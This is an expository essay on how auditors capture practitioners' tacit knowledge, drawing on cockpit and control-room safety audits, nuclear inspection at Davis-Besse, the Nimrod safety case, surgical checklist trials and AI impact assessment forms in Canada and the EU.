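An interviewer needs to know the subject well enough to recognise an incomplete answer. Before Hoffman interviewed experts who read terrain from aerial photographs, he studied the basic concepts so that he wouldn't waste their time with questions like "What is limestone?" Interviewing is also a skill, and *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* describes the knowledge of how to do it as largely implicit. Finding out what an expert interviewer was doing required analysing the interviewer's transcripts.

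Few people are skilled both at studying a job and at doing it, so Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) used mixed teams to analyse 633 tasks for the FAA in *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*. Two human-factors engineers, two air traffic experts and a union representative visited each of three American control centres. The engineers took notes, and the air traffic experts helped explain what the controllers were doing. The teams also held guided discussions with local staff, who told them, for example, that supervisors checked the radar as well as a display they used to predict workload, because the display left out aircraft flying under visual rules. A visiting expert can misread a local habit by assuming it means what it did at their old centre, and the discussions gave controllers a chance to correct such mistakes.

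The interviewer also has to earn trust. Hoffman advises interviewers to show respect for the person's job and skill, and suggests starting with a recent case, partly to build rapport. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* reports that social norms made interviews with anaesthesiologists less effective until the researchers dealt with them. Ordinary conversational norms could easily have this effect, since asking a senior doctor the same question a third time is awkward.

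Trust is not enough when people could lose their jobs for answering honestly. Hoffman observes that much of the expert knowledge missing from procedures consists of "(naughty) departures" from what experts are supposed to do. The most useful answers are therefore often admissions. An outside auditor at Zurich would have met the same fear of punishment as the company's own reporting scheme did. Hall and colleagues had the union's agreement before they visited, and the FAA arranged for at least three union representatives at each centre to support the discussions. An auditor who will report to management or a regulator can offer interviewees less reassurance. Before asking a controller about misreading a "T" as an "F", the auditor should explain who will see the answer and whether anyone can use it against the controller.

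## Watching people at work: audits of normal operations

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Some airlines and air traffic control centres therefore also have a trained observer sit with the crew or controller on ordinary days, and promise not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. The observer audits how people actually work, including habits they no longer notice.

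### The observer in the cockpit

Robert Helmreich's research group at the University of Texas at Austin developed the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) in the 1990s, with funding from the FAA. The group wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Early audits at more than ten airlines found that pilots worked quite differently from how the training departments described. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, published the method's manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, in 2002.

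The observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on a scheduled flight. Most observers are pilots from the same airline, and a few are experienced outsiders. One airline asked its management and its pilots' association each to list suitable people, and chose only those on both lists. Observers make brief notes in a pocket notebook and fill in the form later, so the flight feels as little like an examination as possible.

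Any crew can refuse to be observed without giving a reason, and the observer then asks another crew. An airline can't begin an audit until its pilots' association has agreed. The observer's form has no names, dates or flight numbers, and in 2002 it went straight to the university. ICAO reports that the Texas group had made more than 6,000 observations by then, and that no airline had used any of them to discipline a pilot.

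These protections address the fear that discouraged Zurich's controllers from reporting incidents. But they also prevent an analyst who is puzzled by a form from asking the crew what they were thinking. The observer has to ask during the flight, and the method includes a short interview for quiet periods. One interview question is whether real flights differ from what the pilots learned in training.

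### Threats, errors and the check on the data

Observers record threats and errors. A threat is something from outside the crew that makes the flight harder, such as a storm, a late runway change or a mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or the airline intended. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that crews meet threats and make errors every day, so what matters is how they handle them.

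The 2002 form divides errors into five types: deliberate non-compliance, mistakes in following a procedure, miscommunication, lack of knowledge or skill, and decisions that no rule covers but that add unnecessary risk. The observer also codes who noticed the error, how the crew responded, and whether the error had no consequence, caused another error, or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as the wrong altitude.

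Three or four people from the airline and the pilots' association then check the data against the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded a missing callout as an error but no written procedure requires that callout, the reviewers delete the entry. This makes the counts more consistent, but it can remove unwritten standards from the data. An experienced observer may know that good pilots always make that callout, but the omission will stay in the database only if it clearly added risk.

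Analysts begin with percentages. In an example from Klinect, crews at one airline met a threat from air traffic control on 61 per cent of flights and mishandled 8 per cent of these threats. Across all the airlines in the archive, the figures were 54 per cent and 14 per cent. Analysts read the observers' narratives only after comparing these figures, to find the reasons for any unusual ones. The airline then decides what to change and tells its pilots about the results and its plans.

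### One missed setting on the form

ICAO provides a completed sample form for a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The first officer had one month's experience on this type of aircraft. Before take-off, he forgot to set his airspeed bugs, the markers on the airspeed indicator that show the important take-off speeds. The table compares the codes for this error with what the observer wrote elsewhere on the form.

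| Field | Code | What the observer wrote elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Procedural, number 211: wrong bug settings | The first officer was trying to keep up and sometimes fell behind |
| Who made it | First officer | The captain seemed rushed and kept interrupting him with casual conversation |
| Who noticed it | Nobody | The first officer noticed during the take-off roll and said, "Missed that one" |
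| Crew's response | Failed to respond | The checklist should have caught it, but the crew skipped that item |
| Outcome | Another error | The other error was the skipped checklist item, which had no further consequence |

The codes preserve the sequence of errors and let the airline count similar events on other flights. But they attribute the error to the first officer alone, so someone who saw only the codes might recommend more training for new first officers rather than talking to captains about interruptions, as the narrative suggests. The form includes a "marginal" rating for the crew's workload management, so the captain's part has some effect on the numbers, but that rating is separate from the error.

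The entry "nobody" is also misleading. Perhaps the observer meant that nobody had noticed the error by the time the crew ran the checklist, but in the totals it would count as undetected, even though the first officer noticed it.

The narrative also leaves out some of what the observer knew. He wrote that the captain seemed to be in a rush, but not what gave him that impression. Another pilot can probably guess what it was, but a reader who has never flown has to take his word for it.

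### What thousands of flights show

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that by the end of 2006 the archive held more than 5,500 observations from 28 airlines. Its detailed figures come from about 4,500 of these flights. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats and made about three errors per flight, and only a fifth of flights had no visible error. Crews either did not notice or did not respond to about 45 per cent of the errors, a figure that does not separate the two. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or to an undesired state.

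Observers have since applied the method much more widely. The LOSA Collaborative, a company that one of the Texas researchers founded to run these audits, passed 25,000 observations in 2016. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a similar survey at a British aircraft maintenance facility found errors in 86 per cent of observations. Most of the errors had no consequence, but in 34 per cent of observations an error led to an undesired state, typically because nobody had checked part of an aircraft for damage.

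Other data from the airline audits suggest that many unofficial shortcuts are careless rather than expert. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights where they broke no rule deliberately. The average was 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The number of threats was about the same in all three groups, so the rule-breakers did not simply have harder flights. But the same observer recorded both the breaches and the unintentional errors, and a strict observer would find more of each. A few of the shortcuts could also be ones that the best crews take for good reasons, which the averages would not show.

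At one airline that made changes after its first audit, the share of unstable approaches fell from 34.2 per cent in 1996 to 13.1 per cent in 1998, even though the later audit used stricter criteria for stability. The share of errors that crews caught rose from 15 to 55 per cent. The airline's flight recorders showed a similar fall in unstable approaches. Because recorders also run when no observer is on board, this suggests that the improvement was not limited to observed flights. However, ICAO gives no comparison with an airline that had no audit, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method.

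### The survey in the control room

The air traffic control version is the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS). ICAO published the Spanish edition of its manual as *Estudio de la seguridad de las operaciones normales (NOSS)* (2008). Observers, most of whom are controllers from the same organisation, sit behind a controller for about an hour, then write up the session in another room. Participation is voluntary, and observers leave controllers' names off the form. A group of experts checks every coded threat and error against local procedures.

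Henry reports in *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)* that the archive has more than 6,000 observations from ten countries. Henry works for the NOSS Collaborative, which helps control centres run these surveys. The paper describes two patterns of error that led to very different decisions.

In the first, tower controllers broke procedure in about half the observations by giving headings to departing aircraft without coordinating with the departure controller. The organisation judged the workaround safe and efficient and wrote it into a formal agreement. In the second, controllers did not always look along the runway before clearing an aircraft to take off or land. Managers kept the rule requiring this check and removed some of the distractions behind the problem, including unnecessary automated messages.

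The survey found both patterns but could not show which was safe. Somebody had to judge that afterwards, and Henry does not explain how the organisation decided about the headings. Zurich's long night breaks would also have looked efficient, and survey observers might not have coded them as an error because there were so few written rules against which to judge them.

### Behaviour under observation and rare events

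People often behave differently when someone is watching. Merritt and Klinect call the behaviour of crews who fear consequences "angel performance". The promise of no punishment is meant to prevent it, and seems to work at least partly. On the sample flight to Los Angeles, the pilots repeatedly failed to cross-check altitude changes in front of the observer, who coded this as deliberate. Deliberate breaches are common throughout the archive.

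This shows that crews sometimes depart from their best behaviour while observed, but not how much more often they would do so alone. An airline could find out by comparing recorder data from flights with and without an observer. The observer's form omits dates and flight numbers, so the airline would need a trusted outsider to match forms to flights. The comparison would cover speed and height but not conversation.

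Rare events are harder to observe. ICAO recommends observing around 50 crews in a large fleet. If something happens on one flight in 100, the chance of not seeing it on any of 50 observed flights is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If it happens on one flight in 1,000, the chance is about 95 per cent. An airline would need to observe about 3,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such an event at least once.

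The control room survey deliberately leaves out the worst events. If a reportable incident occurs, the observer ends the session and the survey discards the data, because the incident system will deal with it. Both methods are therefore suited to studying common habits. They can show that crews often skip a check, but not what will happen when skipping it matters.

### Resident inspectors and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

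A longer stay gives an observer a better chance of seeing unusual events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They work there full time, walk around the plant, attend meetings and read internal reports of problems. The NRC has limited postings to seven years, partly so that inspectors do not become too close to the staff.

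In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when they found a hole in the steel about the size of an American football. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had been leaking for years. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

Resident inspectors could not easily have seen the hole, because it was under insulation in a part of the plant that people seldom enter while the reactor is running. But there were signs elsewhere. From 1999, rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff sometimes replaced them every other day. Boric acid also built up on the air coolers, and the extra filter changes and cleaning became routine.

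GAO investigated the NRC's oversight in 2004. It found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed on what they knew. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. The inspectors had spent a lot of time at the plant, but they didn't know enough about this hazard to understand what the filters indicated.

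Employees also withheld some of what they knew. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC in 2001, when the company was trying to postpone an inspection of the nozzles, and agreed to pay $28 million. The inspection that finally exposed the damage took place because cracks at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, had led the NRC to ask similar plants to check their nozzles.

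Davis-Besse shows that years of access are not enough if nobody examines the right part or understands the early signs. But one failure is not evidence that resident inspectors are ineffective, because they may often catch problems early, and such cases get little attention.

### Review by operators from other plants

Visiting operators can bring expertise that a resident inspector lacks. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams visit each plant about every two years and spend much of their time watching people work. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know the job but are not used to the local habits. A visiting shift supervisor might well question the need to change a filter every other day.

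INPO's evaluations did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse either. Many people in the industry believed that boric acid on a hot reactor vessel would dry into fairly harmless crystals. An evaluator who shared that belief had less reason to worry about the deposits, even if he knew the work well.

INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. This probably makes staff more candid, as it does in the cockpit, but people outside the industry can't check whether the reviewers were too lenient with colleagues who may later review their plants.

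### How well an observer must know the work

Garfinkel's "unique adequacy" requirement, which he set out with Lawrence Wieder in 1992, concerns who is fit to observe work. Its weak form requires analysts to be as competent in the work they describe as an ordinary practitioner, because otherwise they will not recognise what people are doing. Its strong form also requires them to describe the work only through the practitioners' own methods, without applying outside standards. An auditor can't accept the strong form, because an audit needs stated criteria.

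The weak form is quite persuasive. On the flight to Los Angeles, an observer who knew nothing about flying might have written that a friendly captain chatted with a new colleague, but a pilot could see that the conversation was badly timed and was making the first officer fall behind.

Meeting the requirement takes a long time. The sociologist David Sudnow spent years learning jazz piano before he described how a player's hands find the notes. Air traffic controllers also need years of training, much of it specific to one centre. Airlines avoid most of this training by borrowing people who already have the skill. ICAO estimates that four pilots, each working for 14 days, could observe 100 domestic flights. An outside auditor would have to hire practitioners, and in a small field such as frontier AI most of them may work for the company being audited or its competitors.

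The trials of the control room survey suggest that it is better to use observers who know the trade but aren't qualified for the exact position they observe. Controllers without that qualification usually wrote better reports than those who had it, apparently because the qualified ones became absorbed in technical details. Henry adds that years of experience have not been a good predictor of who observes well. These are the organisers' impressions, and a "better" report may partly mean one that fits the form.

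Skill in a related job can mislead an observer. The pilot who visited Athis Mons misjudged how hard the controllers worked, while Mackay, who was not a controller, understood them better because she stayed longer and asked questions. An observer may therefore need less skill than Garfinkel demanded to describe a practice, but can need more to judge whether it is safe, because even people who ran reactors for a living at Davis-Besse could misjudge what boric acid does to hot steel.

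## What happens when practice is written up for inspection

What an interviewer or observer learns about a practice usually reaches an auditor as a document. People also document their own work, for example in case notes, checklists and safety assessments, and they know that a manager, an inspector or a court may read them. This affects what they write and sometimes how they work.

### Clinic files that looked bad to researchers

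Garfinkel tried to find out from patients' files how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles decided which applicants to treat. Two graduate students went through more than 1,500 folders. They could nearly always find a patient's sex and age, but basic facts such as occupation and education were often missing. Garfinkel and Egon Bittner explained why in "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967).

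Filling in forms took time that staff could have spent on patients, and nobody could tell them which facts some future researcher would want. The forms also reported on the staff's own work, so staff had a reason not to be too specific. Most importantly, staff kept the files to show that the clinic had dealt properly with a patient if anyone ever questioned the case, rather than for research. They couldn't know what the question would be, so they left brief notes that a colleague could piece together later from what he already knew about how the clinic worked and what kind of patient a phrase suggested.

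The students had the same difficulty when they read the folders. To decide what a folder meant, they relied on what they knew about the clinic's routines, which the study was supposed to discover. They often agreed with each other, but this may only show that they shared assumptions.

A clinic that neglected its patients would also have thin files. To check for this, an auditor could give the same folder to two staff members who had not treated the patient and ask each to explain the case. If their accounts match each other and what the therapist remembers, the notes are adequate for the people who use them. If the clinic were asked to complete every box, its files would look better to outsiders, but staff might spend less time on the notes their colleagues rely on.

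### Organisations that become auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that inspection can reshape a whole organisation. Auditors cannot check every transaction in a large company, so they examine its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch its mistakes, and test a sample. Power called this the "control of control". When auditing spread through British public services in the 1980s and 1990s, hospitals and universities had to create targets, records and sign-offs for auditors to examine. An auditor could then confirm that a hospital had a system for reviewing the quality of its care without judging the care itself.

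Power described two ways this can go wrong. In the first, decoupling, a few people produce documents for the auditor while everyone else carries on as before. In the second, colonisation, staff start to organise their work around what the auditor counts. An observer on the ward could detect decoupling by comparing the documents with what people do. Colonisation is harder to detect because the documents may be accurate, so the auditor would need to know how people worked before the audits began.

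Checking a control system is often sensible, as long as somebody has shown that the system catches the errors that matter. Power's *The Audit Society* is mainly a work of argument and doesn't measure how often that condition fails. His later work is less gloomy than his reputation suggests. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) argues that producing an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing one, but that auditing can also create value. Staff use risk registers, the lists in which organisations track their hazards, to manage risks, but they may also have to answer for what the registers contain. *Artefacts of risk management*, in Risk & Regulation, examines when the second use starts to crowd out the first.

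### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had touched something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and was out of the crew's reach.

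The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. British military regulations had required one since September 2002. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* dates the work to 2001 to 2005.

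The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Among them was the fire hazard from a duct that carried hot air from the engines close to fuel pipes. The project team had not involved enough of the people who operated the aircraft. When a hot-air duct on another Nimrod burst in November 2004, while the work was still under way, nobody properly reconsidered the danger.

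The people who signed the safety case accepted it for different reasons. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately hid from its customer at the handover meetings how many hazards were still open. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and supervised them too little. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Behind all this was a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted from the inquiry in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Writing the argument for a conclusion easily becomes clerical work when everyone is already sure of it.

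Little of what went wrong involved tacit knowledge. BAE Systems withheld the scale of the problem in the meetings, but its reports listed the open hazards, so a careful reader could have counted them. The operators' experience was probably unrecorded, but somebody could have asked them about it. The independent adviser's signature also did harm, because it gave others a reason not to check for themselves.

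### What safety audits find and correct

Nimrod could be an unusually bad case, so a larger sample is useful. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 major accident reports for passages where investigators described what an audit could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure, in four groups. Auditors misjudged how important a threat was, or did not get anyone to act in time as a known problem grew worse. Some audits left people confused about their purpose and scope. Others concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed the critical hazard while praising the organisation's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently".

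The study includes only operations that had a major accident, so it can't show how often audits fail. If an audit led a company to replace a corroded pipe in time, there would be no accident report to analyse. Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident, whereas the auditor had to pick it out from many others.

*Audit masquerade*, a paper by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions, the changes auditors ask for when they find a fault. *Do audits improve the safety of work*, the notes to a podcast episode with Hutchinson, describes the connection between audits and physical improvements in safety as weak. This evidence is more useful in one respect, because it doesn't start from accidents. But changes to paperwork can still affect the work. If an auditor has a company rewrite its procedure for entering a tank, workers may enter it more safely, but somebody would have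 to watch them to find out.

Companies also have reasons to write safety documents that have little to do with preventing injuries. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, point out that a contract may require a safety plan before work can start. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that activities meant to manage safety are primarily a performance, though they may also prevent injuries. Both papers are theoretical. They explain how a plan could satisfy everyone who asks for it without protecting anyone, but they don't show how common such plans are.

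Drawing on *Audit masquerade*, Wassenaar (2024) suggests in *Twice as likely to die* that auditors should compare the work described in the documents with what they learn from observation, interviews and groups of workers, and treat any difference as a finding. The article's broader claim, that auditing has failed in New Zealand, is harder to support. It rests largely on the country's workplace death rate, which was about twice Australia's between 2016 and 2022. But Australian companies have safety audits too, and the two countries may differ in their industries as well as their audits.

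### The case for writing things down

None of this shows that fewer documents would make people safer. Writing can reveal a gap that nobody noticed in conversation. In a table of a paramedic crew's decisions, for example, an empty cell shows that something is missing. Writing also lets outsiders criticise the reasoning. METR could judge Anthropic's evidence inadequate partly because Anthropic had set out its argument. Documents remain when staff leave, and they can bring together evidence from many years. NASA's engineers lacked such an analysis of past flights before the Challenger launch.

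Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He criticised many other military safety cases for being too long, leaving out the operators and assuming from the start that the system was safe, and he complained that auditors checked only the process. But he wanted to reform the documents rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people responsible for the equipment write them instead of routinely hiring contractors. In a December 2009 statement, he said the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

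He is confident that a better document would have saved the aircraft, which is plausible but can't be tested. Whether a document saves lives is easier to test in surgery, because many hospitals have introduced nearly the same form and counted deaths before and after.

### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and fits on one page. The team stops to go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check for allergies, make sure any antibiotics have been given and count the instruments. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses mention any particular concerns.

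Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009 as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The hospitals adjusted the form to suit their own routines, and local teams introduced it with support from the researchers.

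The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Most used a Canadian version of the WHO's checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

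| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| How the checklist arrived | Local teams working with researchers | Hospitals introduced it as the province began to require public reports of its use |

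The obvious explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed there because teams did not really use it. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete compliance, but such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital for *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012). The records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut, but teams usually carried out fewer than half of them. This is decoupling in Power's sense, and an auditor who relied on the records would have missed it.

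Nobody observed the operating rooms in Ontario for the 2014 study, however, so Leape's explanation remains a guess about those hospitals. Also, if people blame poor use whenever a checklist fails, no result could count against the checklist. Researchers need to measure how teams use it separately from whether patients survive.

Other explanations are at least as plausible for part of the difference. Patients in Ontario were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. In the richer half of the eight hospitals, the death rate fell from only 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Ontario's data are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, so a modest benefit is possible there, but not a halving. Three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its improvement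 could have come from other changes or from the researchers' attention.

Later studies suggest that the checklist can help when hospitals introduce it carefully. Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015). Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme in which teams adapted and practised the checklist. Their death rate after surgery fell between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals did not. This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial because the hospitals that finished may have been better at improving anyway.

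Together, the studies show that having the checklist isn't enough to predict the benefit. They fit the view that much of the benefit depends on local practice, such as whether a nurse feels able to stop a surgeon, but they don't establish how much. An auditor can't tell from a completed checklist whether the team talked. To find out, the auditor has to watch some operations or ask several people separately what they discussed.

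### What drops out, and what a template could keep

A better template can preserve some of what people usually leave out when they write up a practice. But every new box is also something to fill in for the inspector, which applies to AI impact assessment forms as much as to surgical checklists. Auditors would therefore have to compare a few completed forms with the work itself. Four kinds of information are particularly easy to lose:

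- Who was in the room. This is the easiest to keep, because the template can ask for each person's role, when they arrived and when they left. A log like that would have shown a lone controller at Zurich on most nights. Names are more difficult, for the same reason that the airline and control room surveys leave them out.

- Rejected options. A template can ask what else people considered and why they decided against it. They should answer at the time, because someone who fills in the box a month later may invent a sensible alternative that nobody discussed. The answer will still omit options that an expert dismissed too quickly to notice.

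- Disagreement. Each person can write down a judgement before the group meets, and the final document can include the spread of views and a signed dissent. This works only if dissent is safe. The assistants at Zurich would probably have left the box empty.

- Doubt. A template can require a range instead of a single estimate, a list of what would change the writer's mind, and the number of unresolved hazards on the first page. That last item would have made the Nimrod safety case much harder to sign, and it would help the public too if nobody redacted it. An experienced person's unease is harder to keep if she can't say what caused it. The template can record that she was uneasy and what she was looking at, so that someone else can go and look.

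## AI impact assessments and the workplaces where AI is used

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment form and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into operation. The same form covers workplaces as different as a benefits office and a border post, so someone who knows how people work in a particular office can contribute that knowledge only if a question allows for it and whoever completes the form consults them.

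### Canada's questionnaire, section by section

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into operation. The score from their answers places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. The table uses the question counts in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

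| Section of the form | Where knowledge of local work could enter |
|---|---|
| 1. Project details | 1.7, teams consulted; 1.13, project description |
| 2. Reasons for automation | 2.2, how the department identified clients' needs; 2.11, whether it considered alternatives without automation |
| 3. Risk profile | 3.6, problems with the existing service, but only those that clients, the media, audits or parliamentary committees have raised |
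| 4. Project authority | Nowhere |
| 5. The system | 5.8, what staff will do if the system is down for a long time (yes or no) |
| 6. The algorithm | Almost nowhere; one box covers rules based on human expertise |
| 7. The decision | 7.1, description of the decision |
| 8. Impact | 8.2, the system's role in the decision; 8.3, whether the task needs judgement or discretion; 8.4, effects on staff roles; 8.8, whether the users and the developers are in different parts of the organisation |
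| 9. Data | 9.12, how staff collect the input data and check its quality |
| 10. Consultations | 10.1, who took part; 10.5, concerns they raised |
| 11. Data quality | 11.4, how the department manages low-quality data |
| 12. Procedural fairness | 12.3.1, whether anyone logs overrides; 12.9, feedback from users; 12.19, monitoring for changes in performance |
| 13. Privacy | Nowhere |

Questions 8.2, 9.12 and 12.9 offer the best chances to record situated knowledge of risk. For example, if a nurse knows that her examination room is too dark for good photographs, that belongs under 9.12. The list of internal groups to consult includes legal services, communications and human resources, but not the staff who will use the system. A department would have to add them under "other" or hear from them through their union.

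The scoring gives departments little reason to make the effort. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points (61.6) can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Consultation is worth only 10 points and the other safeguards 67, so a department could get the full deduction without consulting anyone. The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious on questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but on questions about risk, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer. A few questions now offer "unsure" and require an explanation, which is better.

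Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one department completed an older version of the form. The department's model sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims by whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that staff can close the claims where nothing would change. The department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including those on why the effects on people's rights and dignity would be small. It had consulted five internal groups, but not the officers who recalculate claims. It logged overrides but had no way to collect feedback from users. An experienced officer might know which kinds of claim the model is likely to misjudge, but nothing in the completed form suggests that anyone asked the officers about this.

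One carelessly completed form doesn't show how departments usually complete them. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined the entries for the 409 systems in the AI register that the Canadian government published in November 2025. They found that the entries emphasised technical capability and efficiency and obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that people need to run the systems. This is partly because the register's main fields cover things like capabilities, data sources and vendors. They studied the entries and not the offices, so they can show that the register omits this work but not how staff do it.

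### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement that doesn't apply yet. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe their own processes that will involve the system, how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, the risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The description of processes leaves more room for local knowledge than most of Canada's questions do, because it starts with the work itself.

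The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Already apply | Bans on certain uses, most since February 2025; duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 |
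| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, including the Article 27 assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

Article 27 does not cover a system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. A public hospital could therefore start using software that reads eye scans without making this assessment, although the manufacturer would have to manage the software's risks.

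### What five practitioners said

Crabtree and colleagues talked about risk with five people: the principal data scientist, project manager and director of research at a medical device company, a security expert who works on machine learning in cars, and a policy expert who had worked for the British medical device regulator. They held two video calls with the company, two with the policy expert and one with the security expert, each about an hour long. The researchers had no prepared questions and let people talk about whatever they thought was risky.

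The security expert described a braking system with around 20 sensors, each of which used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the system, and might have to defend it in court after an accident, had told interviewers that the vehicle used no machine learning. He also warned that someone could trigger emergency braking by flashing bright lights at a car's sensors. If engineers encrypted the braking data to protect the driver's privacy, losing the key could leave the car unable to brake.

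The device company's staff worried about dust on images, patients who could not keep still, and software that ran well on one device but had bugs on another. They and the policy expert also described problems with regulation. The bodies that certify devices often lack the expertise to check source code, and it isn't clear how regulators would notice when many small updates add up to a substantial change.

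The research director gave an example from disease screening. In Scotland, a few people in one service did the screening, with tight control over which images went to humans and which to computers. In England, the lowest-paid person looked first and passed doubtful cases up a chain of increasingly expensive staff. He said placing the software at different points in the workflow changed sensitivity (the share of sick people the screening detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

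Suppose the software and a human reader both screen the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. Each has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for referring a patient | Sick people missed | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Both the software and the human must see disease | 19 | 9 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 171 |

The software is identical in both rows, so a test of the software alone could not tell anyone which result a clinic would get.

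Crabtree and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, general frameworks contain none of the risks they found. This is too strong as a claim about which topics the frameworks cover. The older Canadian form already had questions about whether the system connects to other IT systems, whether it needs data from connected devices and whether staff log every change to it. Crabtree and colleagues themselves mention that the US Food and Drug Administration approved one company's software only for the camera model the company had tested it with. They also quote the AI Act's requirement to consider foreseeable misuse and the environment where people will use the system.

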